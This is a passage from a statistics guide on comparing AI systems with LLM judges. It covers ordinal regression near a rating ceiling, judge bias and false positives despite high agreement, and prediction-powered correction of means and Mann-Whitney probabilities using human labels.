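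A reader can recalculate every effect size in this section from the full table of counts. For paired ratings, the report should give the numbers of prompts on which A won, tied and lost. Meissel and Yao describe an effect size based on these counts, the share of wins minus the share of losses among all pairs. In the 60-prompt example, it is 0.13, while the matched-pairs correlation is 0.67.

None of these numbers shows whether the difference is important. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), on null results in finance, argues that no universal threshold can show this, because importance depends on the decision being made. It asks researchers to state the smallest effect that would matter, give a source for it and defend it. A researcher who skips this step still makes a judgment about importance, but readers can't see or dispute it.

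The company that corrects every output before it goes to a customer could calculate such a margin from its costs. Under the correction times assumed earlier, A saves 3.7 minutes per output compared with B, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.0 minutes. If switching to A costs the equivalent of one minute per output, the whole interval lies above the margin and the company should switch. If it costs two minutes, the estimate still favors switching, but the data don't rule out a loss.

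Where no such costs exist, the evaluator can base the margin on the scale itself. Scharrenberg and Sun set theirs at 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, about half the distance between adjacent levels. They were testing whether a model trained to forget certain books had returned to its original level of similarity. They used two one-sided tests, which together show equivalence only if the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. A nonsignificant difference would not have shown equivalence, since a small or noisy sample can also produce one.

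On a 1 to 5 scale, the same rule would give a margin of half a point. A's lead of 0.49 points, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.72, is clearly different from zero but could be above or below that margin. More prompts could settle which. Calling the effect "medium" would hide this uncertainty.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* chose a delta of 0.33 in advance as the smallest effect of interest. It reported no test conclusion for comparisons with less than an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. This threshold is the conventional boundary between small and medium effects, so it is not tied to any consequence of the disagreement that delta measures.

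Borrowing such a boundary is riskier near a ceiling. If 70% of the baseline's outputs get a 5, no improvement can reach a delta of 0.33, so designing a study to detect one that large would be pointless. If 90% get a 5, every improvement stays below 0.147, so even a perfect system's gain would count as "negligible". Before collecting the main ratings, an evaluator should therefore rate a small sample of the baseline's outputs and check that the chosen margin is well below the largest difference the scale can show. If it isn't, the evaluator should change the rubric or the prompts first.

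## Ordinal regression as an alternative to ranks

Rank tests compare ratings, so they can't correct for a ceiling that distorts the link between ratings and quality. They also can't conveniently handle prompts, several judges and repeated calls in one analysis. Ordinal regression can do both because it models how a judge turns latent quality into ratings. But it requires an assumption about how latent quality is distributed, and that assumption is hard to test when ratings have a ceiling.

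### Estimating cut points and means

The section on means started from known cut points and calculated the ratings. Ordinal regression works in the other direction and estimates the cut points from the ratings. In the ordered probit model, a system's quality follows a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, and

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((c_k − m) / s)

where c_k is the cut point between the ratings k and k + 1. Each system has its own mean and can have its own spread, but all systems share the cut points. If the cut points could differ too, the model would fit any two sets of ratings and could not tell a better system from a more generous standard.

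Ratings alone can't determine all these numbers, because adding 1 to every mean and cut point leaves the predicted shares unchanged, and so does doubling every mean, cut point and spread. The analyst therefore has to fix an origin and a unit, and the choice doesn't affect the fit. One option is to set one system's mean to 0 and its spread to 1. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which models the link between judges' scores and human ratings, sets the first cut point to 0 instead.

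In the running example, B's mean is set to 0 and both systems' spread to 1. The observed ratings are then most probable with cut points of about −2.12, −1.44, −0.86 and −0.11, and a mean of 0.75 for A. The predicted share of A's ratings at 4 or below is Φ(−0.11 − 0.75) = Φ(−0.86), or 19.5%, which leaves 80.5% fives. A's average quality is 0.75 standard deviations above B's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.10. Cohen's d for the ratings was only 0.59, partly because the ceiling hides some of A's lead.

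The ordered logit model replaces the normal curve with the similar logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails. It expresses the lead as an odds ratio. A's odds of a rating above any given level are 3.4 times B's (95% interval 1.8 to 6.4), and the model assumes that this ratio is the same at every level. Statisticians call this the proportional odds assumption. Both models reproduce the ratings closely:

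| Share of ratings (%) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, observed | 80 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A, ordered probit | 80 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A, ordered logit | 80 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B, observed | 55 | 25 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B, ordered probit | 54 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B, ordered logit | 54 | 27 | 12 | 5 | 2 |

If the probit model also estimates A's spread, the estimate is 0.86 times B's, with an interval of about 0.53 to 1.38, so the ratings give no good reason to think that the spreads differ. But A's estimated lead falls to 0.59, and the interval for that lead widens to between 0.04 and 1.14. The estimate of A's spread depends largely on its only five ratings below 4.

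### The link to the Mann-Whitney test

With two systems and no other variables, the ordered logit model gives almost the same test as Mann-Whitney. *What Does a Statistical Method Assume?* credits this result to Peter McCullagh (1980). The model's score test measures how quickly the fit improves when A gets a small advantage over B. Each of A's ratings contributes the share of pooled ratings below it minus the share above it.

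In the running example, 32.5% of the pooled ratings are below 5 and none are above, so each of A's fives contributes 0.325. Each four contributes 0.125 − 0.675 = −0.55, each three −0.83 and each two −0.945. The total for A is

80 × 0.325 − 15 × 0.55 − 4 × 0.83 − 1 × 0.945 = 13.485

This is exactly one hundredth of 1,348.5, the difference between U and its expected value in the Mann-Whitney test. The z-scores are 3.99 for the score test and 3.98 for Mann-Whitney. They differ only because the two variance formulas divide by slightly different numbers.

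*Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model* (Harrell, 2022) argues that a reviewer who accepts the Mann-Whitney test should also accept the ordered logit model. This is persuasive for the p-value, but the odds ratio needs more care because it summarizes the whole scale in one number. In the running example, the observed odds ratio is 3.3 for getting a 5, 4.8 for at least a 4 and 8.6 for at least a 3. The model's single estimate of 3.4 is close to the first of these because most of the information is at the top of the scale.

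Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, treats the common odds ratio as a kind of average when the true ratios differ. His example uses 219 cancer patients, 58 of whom received the drug cisplatin, with nausea graded on six levels. The odds ratios calculated from the counts range from 1.4 for the most severe grade to 3.5 for the top three grades combined, and the model's common value is 2.5. That value converts to a probability of superiority of 0.646, compared with an exact value of 0.647. Harrell warns, however, that the average can mislead about a single level, since a treatment may improve nonfatal outcomes and still raise mortality. Similarly, for an evaluator who cares most about harmful answers, the average can hide an increase in those answers.

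Near a ceiling, the conversion itself fails. For an odds ratio r, the formula is

p = r × (r − ln r − 1) / (r − 1)²

For r = 3.4 this gives 0.70, but the observed p is 0.635. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula for continuous outcomes, which have no ties. In the running example, the formula estimates how often A's latent quality is higher than B's, including in the 44% of pairs where both outputs got a 5. Its average error in Harrell's simulations was only 0.005 for outcomes with few levels, but the simulations did not focus on outcomes concentrated at one level. Calculating p from the model's predicted share of each rating, with ties counted as half, gives the observed 0.635.

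### Prompts and judges in one model

Ordinal regression is most useful when more than the system varies. The mean for a single rating can be a sum:

m = system effect + prompt effect − judge severity

If A and B answer the same prompts, the prompt effect accounts for some prompts being harder for both. Unlike the signed-rank test, the model does this without subtracting ratings. Adding an effect for each output accounts for repeated calls, if there are enough outputs to estimate how much these effects vary.

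*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, builds such models step by step. It starts with an ordered logit model that has one effect for the grader, human or automated, and one for the system being graded. Adding a term for each combination of grader and system shows whether an automated judge favors outputs from its own model family. With many graders, a hierarchical version assumes that the human graders' effects vary around one average and the automated judges' effects around another, so the estimate for a grader with few ratings also draws on the rest of its group.

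One of their examples shows why this can be more informative than an agreement statistic. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was below 0 for a set of human and automated graders. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity from the model's predictions, alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly disagreed about how high to score overall, and little about particular items. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the models can find built-in patterns, but not that real judges behave like the models.

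Work on real judges often uses the many-facet Rasch model, which educational researchers developed for panels of examiners. In Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, it has the form

ln(P(rating = k + 1) / P(rating = k)) = quality − judge severity − criterion severity − threshold k

The adjacent-category logit model compares each level with the next, whereas the ordered logit model compares all levels up to a given one with all levels above it. The adjacent-category thresholds therefore don't have to be in increasing order, and a threshold out of order suggests that raters don't use the levels as intended.

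*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this problem when nine language models rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. The thresholds were in order for the questions about sentiment and respect but had no general order for dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models agreed well on the violence question (alpha = 0.76) even though its five levels didn't work as a scale, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem.

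Correcting for severity matters most when different judges score different systems, because a system with a strict judge would otherwise look worse than it is. If every judge scores every output, the correction usually doesn't change the order of the systems. Sunkavalli used 12 essay judges that differed greatly in severity, and tested whether adjusting for severity changed which judges agreed best with human scores. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance.

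A severity correction also can't make a judge's criteria match people's. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 open-weight judges. The judges' model separated good from bad summaries more reliably (a reliability of 0.95, against 0.86 for the human model, on a scale up to 1), but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 with only the seven largest judges and the three expert raters.

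Richer models can also produce estimates that are hard to interpret. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) combine GPT-4's ratings and pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench. They estimate that the judge favors models from its own provider, but they give no interval for this effect, and with GPT-4 as the judge, favoritism is hard to distinguish from those models being better. They also say a preference for the second response is confirmed, although the printed interval, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero.

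### Evidence that it detects more

In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) made an early case for ordinal models in language-model research. They took realistic cut points and variation from six sets of human ratings of machine-written text. For each combination of conditions, they simulated 100 experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. They analyzed the simulated data with an ordered probit model and with a linear model that treats ratings as equally spaced numbers. The ordinal model always had more power, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

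Howcroft and Rieser's comparison favored the ordinal model, so the halving of the required sample is weaker evidence for that model than it would otherwise be. They generated the ratings from an ordered probit model, which made the ordinal model's assumptions true by construction. They also applied a small-sample correction to the p-values for the linear model only, which may explain part of the gap. Šimkovic and Träuble found much smaller differences between tests when they generated ratings from cut points. In the running example, every method detects A's lead easily.

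Linear and ordinal models often agree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared how well labels written by a language model and labels written by people fit certain concepts. An ordinal model gave an odds ratio of 2.38 in favor of the language model (95% interval 1.23 to 4.01), and a linear model gave it a lead of 0.47 points (0.28 to 0.65). *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026) argued that both kinds of model should give similar results because fewer than 21% of its quality ratings were at either end of the scale. That argument doesn't apply to a judge that gives 80% of outputs a five.

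Ordinal models remain rare. In the 94 papers that Syiem and Velloso reviewed, they account for 10 of almost 600 analyses of ordinal data.

### What a ceiling leaves to assumption

The strongest argument for ordinal regression is the reversal in the section on means, where an erratic system had a higher latent mean than the other system (4.9 versus 4.6) but a lower mean rating. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) warns of the same problem with averages of yes-or-no verdicts, where differences in spread cause a lasting bias. An ordered probit model with a separate spread for each system recovers the correct order in large samples if quality is normally distributed.

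With 100 outputs per system, ordinal regression recovers the systems' order only roughly. If the analyst fixes the top two cut points at 3.5 and 4.5 to keep the original units, the standard error of the 0.3-unit lead is about 0.24, and the typical confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. Detecting the lead with 80% power would take roughly 500 outputs per system. The consistent system's spread is also hard to estimate because only about 1% of its ratings are below 4, and a sample without any such rating can't rule out a spread close to zero.

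More ratings on this scale can't reveal the shape of the quality distribution above 4.5. About 61% of the improved erratic system's outputs get a 5, which shows only that their quality is above 4.5. The normal curve implies that their quality averages 5.85. If quality instead has a practical limit and these outputs average 5.0, with everything below 4.5 unchanged, the predicted share of each rating stays the same, but the system's mean quality falls to 4.4, below the consistent system's 4.6. Determining which description is right would require a harder rubric or direct comparisons among the outputs rated 5.

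With small samples, the best-fitting odds ratio can be infinite, as when A gets 100 fives and B gets 90 fives and 10 fours. A Bayesian model avoids this with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data come in. Dubois and colleagues use a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for the system effect, which is half the log of the odds ratio. The most probable odds ratio in this example is then about 15, and doubling the prior's standard deviation raises it to about 45. The ratings show that A is better, but the estimated size of the difference depends largely on the prior.

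Priors for the cut points need the same attention. Those in *Skewed Score* are for a ten-level scale, where their central values imply that about 4% of ratings will be tens. On a five-level scale, the same values imply about 78% fives. An analyst can quickly find such assumptions by simulating ratings from the priors alone. If there are few low ratings, the analyst can also estimate fewer parameters, for instance by giving all systems the same spread or merging levels that the judge rarely uses.

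Merging rating levels often loses little information near a ceiling. Tu and colleagues present a formula by John Whitehead in which the information in a set of ratings is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares at each level, where each share is first averaged over the two systems. This quantity is 0.96 for five equally common levels and 0.68 in the running example. Recording only whether each output got a 5 lowers the 0.68 to 0.66.

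The formula also shows how a ceiling raises the number of outputs needed. To detect an odds ratio of 3.4 with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 62 outputs in total if there are no ties, and 90 with the running example's shares. If 90% of all ratings are fives and the rest are fours, the total rises to 228.

With only two levels in use, the ordered logit model becomes ordinary logistic regression, which for two systems amounts to comparing two proportions. Even in the running example, A's odds of getting a 5 are 3.3 times B's (95% interval 1.7 to 6.1), almost the same as the full model's 3.4 (1.8 to 6.4). For comparing two systems near a ceiling, "80 fives against 55" is therefore about as informative as an ordinal model and much easier to explain. An ordinal model is worth the effort when prompts or judges differ between systems, or when enough ratings fall below the top two levels to estimate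 a spread.

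## Judge errors that no rank test removes

Every test and model so far uses the judge's ratings as its data. If the judge rates longer answers higher and A writes longer answers than B, a rank test will confirm that A's ratings are higher. That result is correct about the ratings, but to find out whether the answers also differ in quality, the evaluator needs information from outside the ratings, usually human labels for some of the outputs.

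### Leniency towards both systems and favoritism towards one

A constant bias shifts both systems' ratings by the same amount, while a differential bias favors one system. A constant bias shrinks the stronger system's lead near the top of the scale. It can also give one of two equal systems a lead if they differ in spread.

Suppose the consistent and erratic systems from the section on means both have a latent mean of 3. With the usual cut points, both have a mean rating of 3.0, and the probability of superiority, p, is 0.5. A very lenient judge that adds 1.6 units to every output's latent score moves both latent means to 4.6. The consistent system then falsely leads on both mean ratings and ranks, as described earlier.

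A differential bias causes errors even when ratings have no ceiling. If a judge's preference for longer outputs raises the ratings of one of two equally good systems by 0.1 standard deviations, a t-test finds a significant difference in about 11% of comparisons with 100 outputs per system, 61% with 1,000 and nearly all with 10,000. The Mann-Whitney test has similar error rates. Collecting more judge ratings makes the problem worse because the test becomes more likely to detect the bias.

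A judge can apply the same lenient rule to all outputs and still favor a weaker system, because that system has more missing points to be wrongly credited. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists for which the correct verdicts were known. In the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. At these rates, a system that covers nine of the ten points gains about 0.1 points per answer, while one that covers five gains about 0.5.

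Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a demonstration with synthetic data, Arawjo compared two versions of a feedback tool on 60 practice interviews, with scores out of 25. The new version wrote shorter feedback and was truly 1.5 points better, but the simulated judge favored longer feedback and scored the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. The judge still appeared to agree well with human labels, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83.

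### False positives despite high agreement

To measure how often such biases mislead a test, Arawjo simulated human scores and added documented judge faults to them. Some judges shifted scores by the same amount in every group, and others by a different amount in each. The largest shift was 0.30 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on a 1 to 5 scale. Other judges gave longer outputs higher scores, avoided or overused the ends of the scale, or occasionally made large errors.

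Across 2,046 scenarios in which the groups were equally good, the Mann-Whitney test on raw judge scores found a difference in 15.4% of comparisons on average. On real judge scores, it found a difference in 63.7%, but that check was deliberately harsh because a different judge scored each group.

Researchers often defend tests on judge scores by showing that the judge agrees with people. A common measure is the quadratic-weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most frequent when kappa was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate fell to 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For simulated judges without bias, the rate stayed at 5% throughout.

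The likely explanation is that large random error hides a bias, while rounding removes the bias when there is almost no random error. A judge with large random error agrees poorly with people, and a small bias in its ratings is hard to detect. As the random error falls, agreement rises and the bias becomes visible. For example, a judge might add a third of a point to its ratings of one system's outputs before rounding to a whole number. If the judge is otherwise exact, every rating rounds back to the correct level. If it also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about 29% of the ratings below 5 move up a level. The bias therefore distorts the comparison most when the random error is small but not negligible.

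The result means that an agreement statistic can't show that a judge is fit for a comparison. The judge in Zhu's study had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals even though nearly all its errors were in the same direction. But a worse judge isn't necessarily safer, because the simulations varied the noise at fixed amounts of bias, whereas improving a real judge may reduce both.

Internal-consistency statistics are even less informative about a judge. Zhu computed KR-20, which measures whether the points on a checklist rank the answers consistently. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Outputs near a ceiling may vary little in quality, so a low KR-20 there can reflect the outputs rather than the judge.

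### The case of 860 student responses

Arawjo also uses real scores to show the problem, within an invented story about an online course. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. The average human scores for the topics were between 3.06 and 3.15 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a test found no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47).

Arawjo used a panel of six judge models from six providers and averaged their scores. Each model saw scored examples from other topics. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the panel's kappa with the human scores was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement".

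The Kruskal-Wallis test, which extends the Mann-Whitney test to more than two groups, gave a p-value of 0.00019 on the raw judge scores. Three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. Essays on distance learning scored 0.17 points below those on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). Compared with the trained raters, the panel overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06.

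A correction based on the 120 human labels, described below, gave a p-value of 0.31 and no significant pairs. This was mainly because it revealed how uncertain the differences were; the largest difference hardly shrank. The firm evidence that the topics don't differ comes from the full set of human scores.

Arawjo then redrew the essays at random 300 times. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judge would usually have looked trustworthy. The corrected analysis and an analysis of the human labels alone each produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws. Arawjo chose the four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that such errors happen with a carefully built judge, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

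### A second judge with a different floor

Evaluators who have no human labels sometimes check their results with a second judge. In *CoMPASS*, the benchmark on emotional attachment, the two judges ranked the eight models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98) but often disagreed about individual effects. Judge A gave the lowest score, 0, to 52.4% of the responses, while Judge B gave it to 8.9%.

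| Result | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest model average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Significant effects of one kind of pressure, out of 24 | 22 | 12 |
| Significant effects of all three kinds combined, out of 8 | 6 | 4 |

The judges agreed on significance for only 14 of the 24 effects in the second row, and in seven cases they disagreed on the direction. Using ranks didn't prevent this, since the tests were one-sided Mann-Whitney tests. Judge B seems to have given a 1 to many responses that Judge A separated into zeros and ones, which turned differences into ties. Adding a point to every score would have left the ranks unchanged.

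*CoMPASS* attributes this to one instruction in the rubric, which was to score ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as 1. The instruction was meant for three of the seven behaviors, but Judge B apparently applied it to all seven.

The problem had been hard to see from the rank correlations between the judges. The correlation between their overall scores was 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but it averaged 0.47 within a single model. The overall correlation is high largely because the models differ so much from one another, so the within-model correlation is the relevant one for comparing conditions within one model. Neither judge is human, so the data also can't show which one is right.

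### What unlimited judge ratings cannot settle

More ratings from the same judge may not reveal the true order of systems either. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when judge ratings can reveal this order without human labels. They assume an unlimited number of ratings and a judge that makes the same kinds of errors for every system and is less likely to give the lowest rating to better outputs.

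With two levels, such as right and wrong, these assumptions are enough to tell which system is better. The share of outputs rated "right" rises with the share that truly are right, so the system with the higher share of "right" ratings is better. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more levels, the ratings can't always determine which system is better. The following made-up example, with percentages at each level, shows why.

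| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, judge's ratings | 36 | 12 | 52 | 2.16 |
| Y, judge's ratings | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.10 |
| X, true levels if the judge is strict | 28 | 20 | 52 | 2.24 |
| Y, true levels if the judge is strict | 10 | 50 | 40 | 2.30 |

If the judge is perfect, the first two rows are also the true levels, and X is better. Now suppose that the judge is strict and rates 40% of the outputs that deserve a 2 as a 1, whichever system wrote them. The true levels in the last two rows would then produce exactly the ratings in the first two, and Y would be better on average. Because the ratings are the same in both cases, we can't tell from them which case is true, however many we collect.

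The ratings give X a probability of superiority of 0.524, but if the judge is strict, the true value is exactly 0.5. With enough outputs, even a rank test such as Mann-Whitney or Brunner-Munzel would then show a significant advantage that X doesn't have.

Such pairs exist by the theorem, but not every order is in doubt. If one system's ratings are far better, there may be no plausible pattern of errors that could reverse the order. Recording only whether each output got a 5 doesn't ensure that the guarantee for two levels holds. A judge is more likely to give an undeserved 5 to an output that deserves a 4 than to one that deserves a 1, so its error rate for each system depends on that system's mix of outputs.

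Vossler and colleagues suggest stating assumptions about the judge as Bayesian priors and checking whether the ranking survives when those assumptions change. On a set of summaries with human ratings, 92% of the 95% intervals this method gave for a system's rank contained the true rank, compared with 73% of bootstrap intervals. The method accounts for the uncertainty better, but it can't supply the missing information about the judge.

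### Correcting a mean with human labels

Human labels supply that information directly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a small random sample of human labels. For a mean, the basic idea is

corrected mean = judge's mean over all outputs + mean of (human rating − judge rating) over the labeled outputs

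In the running example, the judge's means are 4.74 for A and 4.25 for B. Suppose people rate 30 randomly chosen outputs from each system. They rate 12 of A's outputs and 3 of B's as 4 where the judge gave a 5, and otherwise agree with the judge. The human rating minus the judge's averages −12/30 = −0.40 for A and −3/30 = −0.10 for B. Adding these differences to the judge's means gives corrected means of 4.34 and 4.15, so A's lead falls from 0.49 to 0.19 points.

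The 95% interval for the corrected lead is about −0.10 to 0.48, so the evaluator can no longer conclude that A is better. Subtracting the two gaps as if they were exact would give the same lead but a margin of 0.23 points instead of 0.29. The smaller margin is too narrow because each gap is estimated from only 30 outputs. The 60 human labels alone would give a margin of about 0.43, so the judge's scores still help even though the judge favors A.

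A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much to trust the judge:

corrected mean = human mean on the labeled outputs + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabeled outputs − judge's mean on the labeled ones)

The weight λ lies between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1. The simpler formula corresponds to setting λ to the unlabeled share of the outputs, which is 0.7 in the example. PPI++ estimates λ from the data, but the estimate is unstable when there are few labels. Arawjo's package, evalstats, therefore resamples the labeled outputs and moves λ towards 1 if the judge is usually informative and towards 0 if it usually isn't. It also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in λ.

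### Correcting the Mann-Whitney probability

The rank of an output depends on all the other outputs, so averaging ranks over a labeled subset doesn't work in the same way. The probability of superiority avoids this difficulty because it has the same meaning in any random subset. Arawjo corrects it as follows:

corrected p = p from the human labels + λ × (p from the judge on the unlabeled outputs − p from the judge on the labeled ones)

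Suppose the human labels give p = 0.52, and the judge's ratings give 0.60 on the labeled outputs and 0.65 on the rest. The labeled sample seems to have understated A's position slightly. With a weight of 0.8 on the difference, the corrected value is 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.56.

The standard error again comes from each output's standing against the other system. A labeled output contributes its standing in the human labels minus λ times its standing in the judge's ratings, and an unlabeled output contributes only the judge term. If the judge ranks outputs much as people do, the two terms nearly cancel for labeled outputs, leaving little variance.

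In Arawjo's simulations of equally good groups, this version of the Mann-Whitney test had an average false-positive rate of 4.9%, compared with 15.4% for raw judge scores. For a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations, its power was 38.3%, compared with 16.5% for a test on the human labels alone. Arawjo also corrected the signed-rank, Friedman and Kruskal-Wallis tests, as well as several tests of means.

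Like the ordinary Mann-Whitney test, the corrected version is unreliable when groups differ in spread. In a separate check with such groups, the ordinary test had about twice the intended false-positive rate, and the corrected test's rate was also too high. The package has no PPI version of the Brunner-Munzel test, but it has one of Welch's t-test, which is the natural alternative when a difference in means answers the question.

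### Labels, judge quality and conditions

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system, and evalstats reports no PPI results with fewer than 15. The gain from the judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between judge and human scores. With n labels among N outputs per system, PPI is worth about as much as

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

human labels. The table shows this number for 30 labels.

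| Squared correlation | 100 outputs | 300 outputs | Unlimited outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 65 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 107 | 150 |

Arawjo advises a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below about 0.2 not worth using. Even at 0.4, judge ratings of 300 outputs add the equivalent of only 17 human labels, so labeling 17 more outputs by hand may be easier than building and validating a judge.

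The evaluator should calculate the correlation within each system, because pooling the systems can inflate it, as in *CoMPASS*. For the Mann-Whitney test, the evaluator should correlate the outputs' standings. A ceiling tends to lower either correlation, because if the judge gives nearly everything a 5, its ratings can't reflect the differences that people see.

PPI also has two conditions that are easy to break. The labeled outputs must be a random sample from each system, which rules out labeling only doubtful cases. In a paired design, people must also label the same prompts for both systems. In Arawjo's simulations of nonrandom labeling, the corrected Mann-Whitney test averaged 5.1% false positives but reached 25.5% in the worst scenario. The paired t-test and the signed-rank test were more robust than most.

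The evaluator must also tune the judge on data other than the labeled outputs. If the evaluator rewrites the prompt after looking at disagreements on those outputs, the judge will fit them better than it fits the rest, and PPI will underestimate the judge's errors on the rest.

Perfect agreement between the judge and people on the labeled outputs is also a warning sign. A judge that is wrong on 3% of outputs has a 40% chance of agreeing with people on all 30 labels, and PPI would then estimate its error as zero. This can easily happen near a ceiling, where both the judge and people may give almost only fives. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial labeled outputs per system, one rated a point too high by the judge and one a point too low, and disclosing them in the report.

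### Where human labels fall short

PPI moves the judge's result towards what people would have rated, so it inherits any faults in the human ratings. If people also give nearly every output a 5, the corrected means will be close to 5 for both systems, and the differences among the best outputs will remain hidden. Human raters can use a more demanding rubric or a finer scale than the judge, since PPI++ doesn't require the two scales to match. But a judge that gives most outputs the top score would then probably correlate poorly with the human ratings and add little information to them. When people disagree, collecting more labels reduces the noise but doesn't settle what the rating should measure.

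Labeling also takes human effort, which many evaluators adopted a judge to avoid. Comparing ten systems with 30 labeled outputs each requires 300 human ratings, or 600 if two people rate each output.

The numerical advice comes largely from simulations, most of which used one typical distribution of human ratings for the 1 to 5 scale. Arawjo also tested the corrections on real judge scores, but only one set, of 300 app-store reviews, had single ratings from 1 to 5. The human ratings in that set averaged 3.28 with a standard deviation of 1.85, so they were spread across the scale. It is much less certain how well the corrections work when 80% of the human ratings are fives.
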